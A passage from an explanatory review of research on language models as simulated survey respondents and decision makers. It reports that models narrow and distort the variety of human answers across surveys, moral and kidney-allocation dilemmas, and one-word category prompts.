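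| ANES 2016 | GPT-3 | 4,256 | 4 | 0.99 | 50.0% | 75.0% |

The last column uses the effective number of options, so an option that almost nobody chooses adds little to the count. The SocSci210 ratio of 0.49 slightly understates the loss, because it excludes 28 outcomes for which the model gave every simulated person the same answer.

GPT-3 on the ANES is the clear exception. It was a base model, whereas the other three had gone through post-training, which is consistent with post-training removing variety. But four questions from one political survey are too few to establish that, and the datasets differ in many other ways. Part of the narrowing in SocSci210 and the Megastudy also comes from the temperature setting, because Ahn and colleagues used answers generated at a temperature of 0 for both.

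The simulated distributions also had the wrong shape. Ahn and colleagues tested whether the models had only shifted and narrowed the human distribution. They adjusted the human answers to each Megastudy question to match the model's mean and spread, then rounded them back to the scale. Across questions, the skewness (lopsidedness) of these adjusted answers correlated at 0.75 with that of the original human answers, compared with 0.40 for the model's own answers. In SocSci210 the correlations were 0.63 and −0.03, so the skewness of the model's answers was almost unrelated to that of the human answers. Widening a model's answers to the correct standard deviation would therefore not reproduce the human distribution.

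Other work that Ahn and colleagues reviewed also found less variation in models' answers than in people's. In replications of psychology experiments, the standard deviation within experimental groups was 45% smaller for GPT-4 than for people, and 52% smaller for Claude. In an early test with questions that ask for a numerical estimate, the middle half of several models' answers to a question had a range of zero, while the human ranges ran from 108 to 884. Those questions have correct answers, however, so a model that answers accurately would also give the same answer each time.

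### Predicting the question instead of the person

Two studies tested the same simulated people from Twin-2K-500 and reached opposite conclusions. The Twin-2K-500 paper compared each simulated person's answers with the real person's and found high accuracy relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. The Megastudy tested, question by question, whether the simulated answers predicted who would answer high and who would answer low, and found an average correlation of about 0.2.

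Ahn and colleagues explain the disagreement with a deliberately crude predictor, which ignores everything about the person and predicts the average of other people's answers to the question. If most people answer 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, predicting 4.5 for everyone is quite accurate. On the creators' measure, this predictor reached 92.6% of the accuracy with which people repeated their own answers, and the language model reached 89.0%. The crude predictor did better than the model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. However, it needs human answers to the question, which a researcher hoping to replace a survey doesn't have.

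To measure how well the models predicted differences between individuals, Ahn and colleagues subtracted each question's average human answer from both the human and the simulated answers. For a human answer, the result is the person's deviation, meaning how far above or below the average they answered. The squared correlation between the human and simulated deviations ranged from 1.8% in SocSci210 to 10.8% in the ANES. The models did use the personas to some extent. When the researchers randomly reassigned the Megastudy predictions to other participants, the squared correlation fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04%.

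No predictor could reach 100%, because people change their minds. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered the same questions twice, a median of about four weeks apart, which allowed Ahn and colleagues to split the variance of the deviations into parts:

| Part of the variance | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stable tendency across all questions | 6.4% | Someone gives high ratings to nearly everything |
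| Stable reaction to a particular question | 54.8% | Someone who likes most music can't stand opera |
| Change between the two occasions | 38.8% | Someone answers 3 in May and 4 in June |

Most of the predictable variation thus lies in how people react to particular questions. The model recovered only about a tenth of it, while a person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

This helps to explain why richer personas improved the predictions only slightly. In the Megastudy, the squared correlation was 0.1% with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic traits, and 4.4% with the person's full record from earlier surveys, including personality measures, cognitive tests and economic preferences. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models did no better than GPT-4.1.

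The records held more information than the language models extracted. A simple statistical model (a ridge regression) trained on the same records reached 9.0% in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, where the language model reached 5.3%. The regression had an advantage, because it could learn from other participants' answers to the target question. But even 15.4% is far below the 61.2% of the variance that was stable, so much of what separates people was either missing from the records or hard to infer from them. The language model did best on ten questions about whether the participant supported a policy. On those, correctly predicted reactions to the particular question made up 13.4% of the variance in deviations, compared with 0.4% on 29 questions of other kinds. Personas seem informative mainly when the question is close to something they mention.

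### Flattened groups and exaggerated differences

Critics often say that models "flatten" social groups, portraying their members as more alike than they are. The near-unanimous subgroups that Li and colleagues found are an extreme case.

Flattening can make the differences between groups look more important than they are. *When Synthetic Users Fail* measured this with ten questions from the American General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Two Claude and two Llama models answered for about 100 respondents per question. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% among simulated ones.

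The size of this difference is easier to see with a yes/no question put to two groups of equal size. If 56% of one group and 44% of the other say yes, group membership explains 1.5% of the variation in answers. For it to explain 67%, 91% of one group and 9% of the other would have to say yes.

The exaggeration appeared in both surveys for nearly every combination of question and group, and it was at least as strong in the more capable models as in the smallest one. When the researchers used the simulated answers to pick the group most favourable to some position, as a marketer or campaign might, they picked the wrong group at least half the time. In up to 41% of cases on the World Values Survey, the models produced a difference between groups that did not exist among people.

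The ChatGPT ratings from 2023 show the same exaggeration in American politics. Simulated Democrats rated liberals more warmly and conservatives more coldly than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans' ratings were also too extreme. The errors were 10 to 20 points on the thermometer. They partly cancelled out in the overall averages, which is one reason those averages looked reasonable.

Studies disagree about differences between groups. According to Li and colleagues, Boelaert and colleagues found substantially less variation between subpopulations in the models' answers than in people's. Some of the disagreement may come from the measures. If variation within groups shrinks a lot, group membership can explain a larger share of the remaining variation even when the groups have moved closer together. This cannot fully explain the disagreement, because *When Synthetic Users Fail* also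 found that the gaps themselves were two to four times too large. The studies also used different models and persona traits, and models may caricature people by American party label more than by most other traits. Reduced variation within groups is the better-supported finding.

### Lost links between answers

A simulated sample can match the distribution of answers to every survey question and still misrepresent how individuals combine those answers. For example, if half of a town's residents support only a tax cut and the other half support only a new library, a model could get both 50% figures right and still have a quarter of its simulated residents supporting both. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* therefore argues that matching answers one question at a time is a weak test, and that studies should also compare the correlations between answers.

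The political scientists who tested ChatGPT also examined how people's traits relate to their ratings. They ran 22 regressions of thermometer ratings on traits such as age, income and party, once with the human ratings and once with the simulated ones. The two coefficients differed significantly in 48% of cases, and in about a third of those they had opposite signs. A researcher using the simulated ratings to study who feels warmly towards whom would thus have reached the opposite conclusion about 15% of the time. The model did best on ideology, exaggerated the influence of party, and did much worse on other traits.

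Taste in art and music provides a test outside politics. Researchers used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to create 554,940 surrogates of respondents to the American Survey of Public Participation in the Arts. The surrogates liked more things than real respondents did. Sociologists call people with broad tastes "cultural omnivores", and the researchers described the surrogates as "super-omnivorous". The surrogates also completely distorted the patterns of which tastes go together in real people, reproduced outdated links between social class and taste, and caricatured the tastes associated with gender and race.

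This result suggests that homogenised answers may not always reflect what most people think. A general tendency to say yes, which has little to do with majority opinion, could also make simulated people resemble each other. It would change the averages as well as the spread.

### Where simulated samples do well

Most of the successes concern averages. *When Synthetic Users Fail* found that models reproduced population-level distributions reasonably well, though it criticized everything below that level. Across the Megastudy's questions, the average simulated and human answers correlated at 0.77, so GPT-4.1 was fairly good at predicting which questions would get high answers. GPT-3's simulated votes for ANES respondents remain a strong result. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 for them, using a version of the correlation designed for yes/no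 data. The same review mentions a laptop study in which GPT-3.5's estimates of what buyers would pay for storage and memory were 64% to 90% of the human figures, which may be good enough for a rough first look at a market.

One team built simulated versions of about 1,000 Americans from self-reports that included two-hour interviews. The simulations matched participants' answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. But Ahn and colleagues note that the team didn't compare this with the accuracy of predicting the average answer to each question, a baseline that was hard to beat in Twin-2K-500. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the interviews contributed.

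Favourable conclusions about simulated respondents are common partly because many researchers check only group-level results. Ahn and colleagues classified 52 empirical papers that support the use of simulated respondents. Under their criteria, 35 checked only averages or other group-level results, 11 compared distributions, and six compared predictions with each person's answers to several questions.

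The choice of survey may also improve the models' results. The political scientists considered the ANES an easy test for ChatGPT, since it is a well-known American survey and both waves took place before the model's training ended. When they tried other surveys and other countries, the results were often worse.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, used less familiar material and much newer models. Their human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees, who had rated 68 statements about their performance, engagement at work and attitudes to change. They gave profiles of 100 of these employees to 47 language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each profile contained eleven facts, such as age, education, position and length of service. A score from 0 to 1 combined five comparisons with the human data: the distribution of answers to each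 statement, the correlations between statements, the questionnaire's internal consistency, an indirect effect of attitudes on performance, and differences between demographic groups.

The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.813. In an earlier test, a held-out group of 53 real employees had scored 0.825 against the rest. A second sample of 100 real people scored below the best models, so a sample of this size is too small for the score to separate the best simulations from people. The models still may not have reproduced the human spread, because the distribution of answers makes up only a quarter of the score. A copula fitted to the other 163 employees scored 0.824. This is a statistical model that copies the distribution of answers to each statement and the correlations between statements. It uses no language model and costs almost nothing to run.

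Newer models were not clearly better. In five of ten product lines, the latest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and no latest release scored higher than an earlier one by such a margin.

The audit also tested 14 "decision models", a type of language model that became available in autumn 2026. These models return a probability for each point of a rating scale instead of writing an answer. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged these probabilities over the 100 employees, the result was much closer to the human distributions than when they first rounded each employee's expected answer to a single point.

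Rounding a model's expected answer removes variety. Suppose a model gives an employee a 40% chance of answering 3, a 35% chance of answering 4 and a 25% chance of answering 5. The expected answer is 3.85, which rounds to 4 and discards the 65% chance of a different answer. If many employees have similar probabilities, they all receive a 4. A model's probabilities may therefore contain some of the variety that simulated samples lack, but it is lost when the researcher asks for one best answer per person. Still, for every decision model, the probabilities predicted a person's answers less well than the answer frequencies of other employees did.

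### What a persona leaves out

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also measured how much the eleven facts in their profiles could reveal about an employee's answers. They fitted a regression to the 163 employees outside the test group and used it to forecast the answers of the 100 in it. Its forecasts were only 1.0% better than forecasts based on the answer frequencies of other employees. Two women of the same age, education and position may feel differently about their work because one has a bad manager, and the profiles don't include that.

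Most of the personas in these replications also gave few details. Those of Li and colleagues left out age, income and party, although GPT-3's predictions of votes had depended heavily on party labels. When the political scientists removed political traits from their ChatGPT personas, errors rose sharply for politically charged groups such as the two parties, gays and lesbians, and Muslims. Removing only the other traits made almost no difference.

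When a persona leaves out details that affect people's answers, it is hard to tell why a simulated sample varies too little. If a model gives the most likely answer for each profile, the sample will be too narrow even if the model accurately represents how people with that profile differ. One answer per persona at a temperature of 0 is not enough to distinguish this case from one in which the model represents the group as too uniform. The token probabilities that Li and colleagues read are more informative here, though unstable. GPT-4 could have divided its probability among the abortion options for a given persona, but for most personas it put nearly all of it on one option.

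Part of the variation in human answers comes from hesitation, as when people in Twin-2K-500 changed their answers between the two occasions. Even a very detailed persona could not reproduce that part.

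## Choice experiments with moral dilemmas, advice and trade-offs

Most survey replications record one answer per simulated person, which shows little about how firmly a model chooses. Choice experiments show more because researchers put the same dilemma to a model many times and sometimes let it decline to choose. When models have to pick one of two options, they keep picking the same one, even on questions that divide people. When they may abstain, their behavior depends heavily on the question. In one experiment on kidney transplants, models almost never left the decision to chance, but in another they did so far more often than people.

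### Advice on dilemmas that divide people

Taubenfeld and colleagues took 155 statements from psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and used a language model to turn each into several short requests for advice. After human checks, 2,262 dilemmas remained. In one, a manager who is as frightened of layoffs as the rest of the team asks whether to admit the fear or hide it. Ten people judged each dilemma, drawn from a pool of 550 raters who were mainly American and British. The researchers then asked 25 models for advice on every dilemma, 20 times each, at a temperature of 1.

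On dilemmas that split the raters evenly, a model gave its more common recommendation in over 91% of its answers on average, or about 18 out of 20. When ten models from different families gave one answer each, over 83% of the answers gave the more common recommendation. Both figures are far above what coin tosses would produce.

The small number of raters can't explain this result. Even if the population favoured one action by 70% to 30% in each of these dilemmas, ten people drawn from it would show only about 71% agreement.

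A model's answers can be uniform without matching what most people think. When at least 80% of raters agreed on an action, some frontier models still recommended the opposite in 15% to 20% of cases. Nine in ten raters thought the frightened manager should hide the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it. In another dilemma, someone has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All the raters preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking.

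The prompt required a single recommendation, so these results show concentration but not whether models are decisive without that requirement. Taubenfeld and colleagues added it because, in early trials, most models often replied that both options were possible. Even with the requirement, the judge model could not identify a choice in 4% of replies.

The human raters had more freedom because they could answer that the two actions were about the same, but they did so in only 7% of their judgements. Models may well hedge more than people do in ordinary conversation. The comparison is rough because the raters could only press a button, whereas a model can discuss the merits of both sides in a long reply. Taubenfeld and colleagues also noticed that a noncommittal reply often still leans towards one action, which a user could learn by insisting on a clear answer.

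### Choosing who receives a kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models' choices with those of people in earlier experiments on organ allocation. In the first comparison, two patients need the only available kidney. They differ in age, how much they drank before their diagnosis, or how many children depend on them. Nine of the 14 pairs differ in one of these attributes, and five differ in several. The models went through all 14 pairs 60 times at a temperature of 1. Like the human participants, they had their earlier answers available.

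Dickerson and colleagues then measured how often each group chose the patient who was less popular within that group.

| Who answers | Choices of the less popular patient |
|---|---|
| People | 17.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2% |

For Llama, 0.2% is two answers out of 840. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. The human figure also includes disagreement between people, so the table is better evidence of homogenisation than of decisiveness.

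A second comparison suggests one reason the models' answers rarely changed. Dickerson and colleagues created eight patient profiles by combining two ages (30 and 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month and five a day) and two states of health (no other major problems, and skin cancer in remission). They paired each profile with every other, which gave 28 choices, and compared the answers of 289 people with those from 30 runs of each model.

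People generally put age first, but sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Several models nearly followed a rule based on a single attribute. The two DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient whatever the other attributes were, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 favoured the lighter drinker. The published win rates show that the models did not follow these rules quite strictly. If age always decided, even the least favoured young profile would beat all four old ones, winning at least 57% of its seven comparisons. In DeepSeek-R1's answers, that profile won 53%.

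Deciding by a single attribute makes hard choices easier. Suppose one patient is 30, drinks heavily and has had cancer, while the other is 70, healthy and hardly drinks. Someone who weighs all three attributes may find them almost equally deserving and hesitate, but someone who looks only at age can choose immediately and will make the same choice next time. Dickerson and colleagues inferred these rules from the models' choices, so they can't tell whether the models reasoned this way.

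The third comparison used pairs of patients from a study of how stable people's moral preferences are. When one patient was better on every attribute, more than 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. On pairs that had divided people, most models often favoured the patient most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to expected years of life and the hours a patient could work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list. As with the advice dilemmas, some of the models' consistency came from firmly choosing an option that most people did not prefer.

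### Firmer choices in newer models

Neither experiment shows whether a model would give the same answer to a differently worded question. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, designed their scores to check this. They put 302 ambiguous dilemmas to 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each dilemma, one of two actions breaks a moral rule such as "Do not kill". In one, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them.

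Sauter and Schirmer asked about each dilemma in three wordings, put the actions in both possible orders, and repeated each of the six versions ten times. A model's score for a dilemma is the average share of rule-breaking choices over the six versions:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6,

where each s is the share in one version. A score near 0% or 100% is good evidence of a firm choice, because every version has to agree. If the average is 5%, for instance, the six shares add up to 30%, so no single version can have a share above 30%.

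A score near 50% is harder to interpret. The invented models below reach it in three different ways. The third depends on a rule in Sauter and Schirmer's method, which counts a version as 50% if the model never gives a usable answer to it.

| Invented model | Share when the rule-breaking action comes first | Share when it comes second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided between the actions | 50% | 50% | 50% |
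| Always picks the first action | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always refuses to answer | Counted as 50% | Counted as 50% | 50% |
| Firmly keeps the rule | 5% | 5% | 5% |

For 19 of the 22 models, the median score was below 50%, so they usually kept the rule. Newer releases from Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to keep it more firmly than older ones, often with scores below 25%. Sauter and Schirmer contrast this with the 2023 results of Scherrer and colleagues, who wrote the original dilemmas. Models were more uncertain then, with scores around 50%.

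Larger models and proprietary models were also more decisive. On the 108 dilemmas that Sauter and Schirmer used to compare types of model, proprietary models scored within ten percentage points of an even split on 5.8% of dilemmas, compared with 14.1% for open-weight models. For models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the figure was 17%.

Newer models clearly give firmer scores, but part of this trend may come from lower sensitivity to the order of options and fewer refusals, rather than less hesitation. Order sensitivity and refusals both pull the average towards 50%. Older models were often more sensitive to order, and the oldest Llama model in the study, Llama 2 7B, refused or gave unusable answers far more often than the others.

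Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people, most of them young Europeans, on 20 of the dilemmas. Respondents chose the rule-breaking action 57% of the time on average. On 12 of the 20 dilemmas, between 30% and 70% of respondents chose it. Recent Claude and GPT models scored in that range on at most four. But each person answered a given dilemma only once, so the survey did not measure hesitation.

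Most of these results come from models with reasoning mode switched off. Switching it on for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B changed their average scores by at most 2.5 percentage points in all but one comparison, so the models' firmness does not seem to depend on reasoning being off. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that preference optimisation may have made proprietary models more decisive by penalising noncommittal answers, but they did not test this.

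### Permission to abstain

Forcing a choice hides hesitation, so Dickerson and colleagues repeated their first experiment with a third option, "Flip a coin". People chose it for all sorts of pairs, but models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but still much less often than people.

The models might have avoided that option because tossing a coin over someone's life sounds callous. Dickerson and colleagues therefore tried four replacements: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash abstained, but abstention remained rare with all four wordings.

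In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), three of the same four researchers, got nearly the opposite result with a different kidney dilemma. They described two patients who are identical except that one used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs. That patient has stopped, is unlikely to relapse, and has the same prospects of recovery and life expectancy as the other. Respondents could give the kidney to either patient or choose "Decide Randomly". The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning.

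Among the human participants, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, 3.2% gave it to the other patient, and the remaining 29% or so decided randomly. The models decided randomly in 82.6% of trials. However, Llama 4 Scout never decided randomly and almost always chose the patient without the habit, while GPT-5.4-mini gave the kidney to the patient with the habit in about a fifth of trials.

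Hosseini and colleagues also changed the wording of the third option for five of the models.

| Third option | Share of trials in which models chose it |
|---|---|
| "Decide randomly" | 79.3% |
| "Leave it to chance" | 77.8% |
| "Flip a coin" | 73.5% |
| "Decline to choose" | 59.1% |

So the models readily chose to flip a coin here, which rules out a general aversion to that phrase.

Whether a random choice counts as indecision is debatable. A lottery can be a considered policy of giving both patients an equal chance, and the models' other answers fit that reading. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the unfairness of deciding based on the patient's habit at 5.6, compared with 3.9 for people. Hosseini and colleagues examined the written reasoning or explanations of five models. In 97% of the cases where a model had rated the patient highly responsible and still decided randomly, the text described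 the patient as responsible but gave fairness as the reason to disregard this.

How decisive a model appears depends on the definition. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the third option every time, under all four wordings, so they appear completely undecided if being decisive means picking a patient, but completely decided if it means repeating the same answer. The wording closest to true abstention is "Decline to choose". Models chose it in most trials, but Hosseini and colleagues have no human figure for that wording, so it is unclear whether people would have abstained less.

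Hosseini and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier experiment to how the patients differ. Age, dependants and health are widely accepted reasons for preferring one patient, and models act on them. In the later experiment, the patients differ only in past behaviour that is no longer medically relevant, and models decline to act on it. This explanation is plausible, but the models also changed between the studies, and only Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both. Both experiments would need to be run on the same models to separate the effect of the scenario from that of newer training.

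Language models are not generally reluctant to abstain. Models often chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" on the legal questions discussed earlier, and many prefer the midpoint of a rating scale. In the early kidney experiment, some models committed to a choice where people hesitated, but this doesn't justify expecting the same on other questions.

### Changes of wording and format

If a model's choice in a dilemma is firm, it should stay the same when only the presentation changes. Dickerson and colleagues tested this on their 14 original pairs by starting a new conversation for every pair, shuffling the order of the pairs, and describing the second patient first.

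| Change | Least affected | Most affected |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation for each pair | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no change | Claude 3.5 Haiku, different patient in 36% of pairs |
| Pairs in a different order | Three models, no change | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 43% |
| Second patient described first | Two models, no change | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 36% |

Nearly all these reversals involved pairs of patients with different numbers of dependants. The models mostly kept their choices when the patients differed in age or drinking. A model's choices can thus be stable on one consideration and change easily on another, even though its answers within a single format look equally consistent on both.

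The single-attribute rules were less stable than the individual choices. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put light drinking ahead of youth when the conversation history was present, and reversed that order when it was absent. The models answered confidently under each rule, but a person who switched between the rules because the questionnaire changed would not seem to have a settled moral view.

The temperature test produced an even odder result when two patients differed only in whether they had one drink a day or two. GPT-4o chose the lighter drinker in every run at a temperature of 1, but the heavier drinker in every run at temperatures of 0 and 2. Temperature doesn't change which answer is most likely, so something else about the runs probably differed. Unanimous answers under one set-up therefore didn't guarantee the same answer under another.

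The effect of letting models abstain also depends on how the questions are asked. In the study by Hosseini and colleagues, models initially answered questions about several scenarios in one conversation, along with questions about responsibility and fairness. When the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, the share of random decisions fell from 83% to 64%, apparently because the models could no longer follow the pattern of their earlier answers. This is still more than double the human share, so the format explains only part of the difference.

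The models also responded to changes in the facts, as a sensible adviser should when the information is relevant. Hosseini and colleagues tried a version about hip replacements, in which smoking raises the risk of complications after surgery. Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the non-smoker in 85% of trials, although it had always decided randomly in the kidney and lung cancer versions.

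Sauter and Schirmer made such changes systematically by adding a clause about the good consequences of breaking the rule, describing the suffering that breaking it would relieve, or replacing a stranger with a friend or relative. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, whether or not they had strongly favoured keeping it before. In the survey, which used fewer dilemmas, people shifted by 8 to 12 points.

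Averages of this size can hide complete reversals. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were rarely close to an even split in the original dilemmas, but their preferred action often changed when the context did. In one dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, spelling out the harm that a ban would prevent shifted human opinion moderately, while some models went from never choosing the ban to always choosing it.

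### Why a uniform answer can predict people well

Language models' uniform answers don't reflect how much people vary, but they can be an advantage in predicting what a particular person will choose. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked Americans to choose between pairs of life stories, each three to five paragraphs long. The stories described a person's work, family, friendships and death, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. The question was "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Their main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, and GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs.

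GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than did the choice of another person who had read the same two stories. Some of this advantage follows from simple probability, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model understood people better than they understand each other.

Suppose a share p of people prefer the first life, and p is more than half. Two people drawn at random agree if both choose the first life or both choose the second, which happens with probability

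p² + (1 − p)².

If a share p of people choose the majority option, a model that always chooses it agrees with a random person with probability p. Unless everyone agrees, this is higher than the probability that two random people agree. With a 70/30 split, the model agrees with a person 70% of the time, while two people agree 58% of the time. Two people agree less often because their own tastes and momentary doubts sometimes lead them to the minority choice.

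The model doesn't even have to identify the majority correctly every time. If it does so with probability a, it agrees with a random person with probability

ap + (1 − a)(1 − p).

This exceeds the agreement between two people whenever a is greater than p. The last column of the table assumes that the model identifies the majority 90% of the time.

| Share of people in the majority | Another person agrees | Model that always names the majority's choice | Model that names it 90% of the time |
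|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 58% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 66% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95% | 86% |

Abdel Haq and colleagues recognized that the model might win only because its answers were less noisy than a person's. Some of their participants saw the same pair in two surveys, which showed how often people change their answers. With this and other data, they separated noise from real differences in taste and estimated that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. By the rule above, such a model should beat another person on most pairs where the majority is smaller than that.

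The same algebra shows that predicting individuals and imitating a population are different goals. A model whose answers varied exactly as people's do would choose the first life with probability p. It would agree with a random person as often as another person does, but less often than a model that always chose the majority's answer. GPT-5.4's success is therefore compatible with homogenisation. It also provides no evidence about hesitation, because both people and the model had to choose one of the two lives.

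Abdel Haq and colleagues wanted to know how people on the whole trade one feature of a life against another, for example how much income would compensate for a shorter life. They were explicitly not trying to reproduce the distribution of human answers. For longevity and hardship at work, the values they inferred from GPT-5.4's direct choices were within 50% of the human estimates. This may be useful to an economist who needs a rough average, but estimating how many people would refuse the trade also requires the spread of answers.

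A majority guess is also of limited use for people with unusual preferences. Dickerson and colleagues asked eight models to predict the kidney choices of 132 people, who had each judged a different set of pairs. Without any information about the person, the models were right 54% to 64% of the time. Showing the models 20 of the person's earlier choices brought little or no systematic improvement, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 57.2%. A simple decision tree fitted to the same 20 choices was right 77% of the time, so the choices contained information about each person's priorities that the language models made little use of.

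## One-word questions with many acceptable answers

A choice between two lives or two kidney patients leaves little room for variety because it allows only two answers. "Name a tree" has hundreds of acceptable answers, and none is more correct than the others, so if models agree, correctness can't be the reason.

### How the census works

Parikh used 96 prompts, each ending with "Reply with one word only." In 95 of them, the model has to name a member of a category, such as a cheese, a philosopher or a smell. The other is "Pick a word." Parikh planned to give each prompt to 105 models eight times, in a new conversation each time, at a requested temperature of 1. Some models went out of service before finishing, which left 78,348 valid answers.

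A script reduces each reply to a single lower-case word, merges plurals and spelling variants, and counts exact matches. For example, "Cheddar" and "cheddar." count as the same answer. This method needs no embeddings or judge model.

In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the answers. "Sahara" made up 99% of the answers for deserts, and "hammer" 95% of those for tools. The most common answer had a median share of 58%. Answers were least concentrated for virtues, where "honesty" led with 23%. When models could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time, followed by "apple" at about 5%.

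The one-word instruction doesn't explain this concentration of answers. When Parikh dropped the instruction, "oak" still led with 95% of the answers for trees, and "rose" fell only from 93% to 85% of the answers for flowers. Names are an exception. "Picasso" was the most common painter in one-word replies, but Vincent van Gogh led when models could write more. Small models don't explain the concentration either, since the leading answer averaged 64% among the 87 models from major laboratories and 56% among the other 18.

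### The surprisal score

To measure how conventional each model is, Parikh scored its answers against those of all the other models. The surprisal of an answer a, in bits, is

s(a) = −log₂ [(n(a) + 1) / (N + V)],

where n(a) is how often the other models gave that answer, N is the total number of their answers to the prompt, and V is the number of distinct answers, including those of the model being scored. Adding 1 keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer.

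Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers to "Name a tree", and the model being scored answered "oak" six times, "maple" once and "baobab" once. This invented example has five distinct answers, so the denominator is 832 + 5 = 837.

| Answer | Times other models gave it | Times this model gave it | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 790 | 6 | 0.08 |
| Maple | 30 | 1 | 4.75 |
| Pine | 9 | 0 | |
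| Willow | 3 | 0 | |
| Baobab | 0 | 1 | 9.71 |

The model's average for this prompt is (6 × 0.08 + 4.75 + 9.71) / 8 = 1.87 bits, and about two-thirds of that comes from the one "baobab" answer. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers to every prompt. Each extra bit means that its answers are, on average, half as likely among the other models. Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4. A third of Phi-4's answers were unique to it.

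A model can score high because it consistently gives unusual answers or because its answers vary a lot. Claude Fable 5, which scored 1.76, named "gouda" as a cheese and "mango" as a fruit all eight times. WizardLM-2 scored 3.04, but at a temperature of 0 its score fell to 0.94, the lowest of all. Its most likely answers were conventional, and its unusual ones came from random sampling. Parikh therefore also computed scores using only each model's most frequent answer to each prompt. By this measure, Fable 5 scored 1.81 and WizardLM-2 scored 1.95.

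### The comparison with American students

Parikh could compare the models with the American undergraduates for 20 of the categories. The students had listed members of each category around 2004, and the comparison counted only the first item on each list. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'.

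The models also rarely gave some of the students' second most common answers. "Orange" was the first fruit named by 14% of students, but it accounted for three of 828 model answers. "Tomato" was the first vegetable named by 11% of students and made up 0.2% of model answers, though this may be because a tomato is botanically a fruit.

The gap remained when Parikh gave each model one vote, in the 14 categories for which the full distribution of student answers was available.

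| Average over 14 categories | Models, one vote each | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the leading answer | 75% | 34% |
| Effective number of answers | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The study tested more than 700 students. Sample size probably explains a small part of the difference in the effective number of answers, but it hardly affects the share of the most common answer.

The models' most common answer matched the students' in only five of the 14 categories. Still, 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one student had given.

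The students were writing longer lists, so the two groups did not do quite the same task. Wording matters too, since "diamond" made up 30% of model answers for "a gemstone" but 88% for "a precious stone", the wording the students saw. For the six categories where the wording differed, Parikh used the students' version with a smaller set of 44 models.

The students' answers also reflect their time and place. *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories* (Banks and Connell, 2022) compares the dances that Americans named most often in two such studies: the waltz, frug, twist and foxtrot in 1969, and ballet, tango, salsa and hip hop in 2004. For *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing* (2026), Zheng, Brady and colleagues asked 1,011 Australian adults to list birds. The blue tit, the second most common answer in a British study, was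 not on the resulting list.

These differences could explain why models and students often had different favourite answers. They are less likely to explain why the models' answers were more concentrated, because a sample with a wider range of ages and backgrounds would probably give more varied answers than undergraduates.

The clearest exception was "country". Of the students, 66% named the United States, where they lived. The models named it twice in 820 answers and spread their choices over Japan, France, Canada and others. In the remaining category, occupations, "doctor" made up 33% of the students' answers and 32% of the models'.

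### Shared second choices and common words

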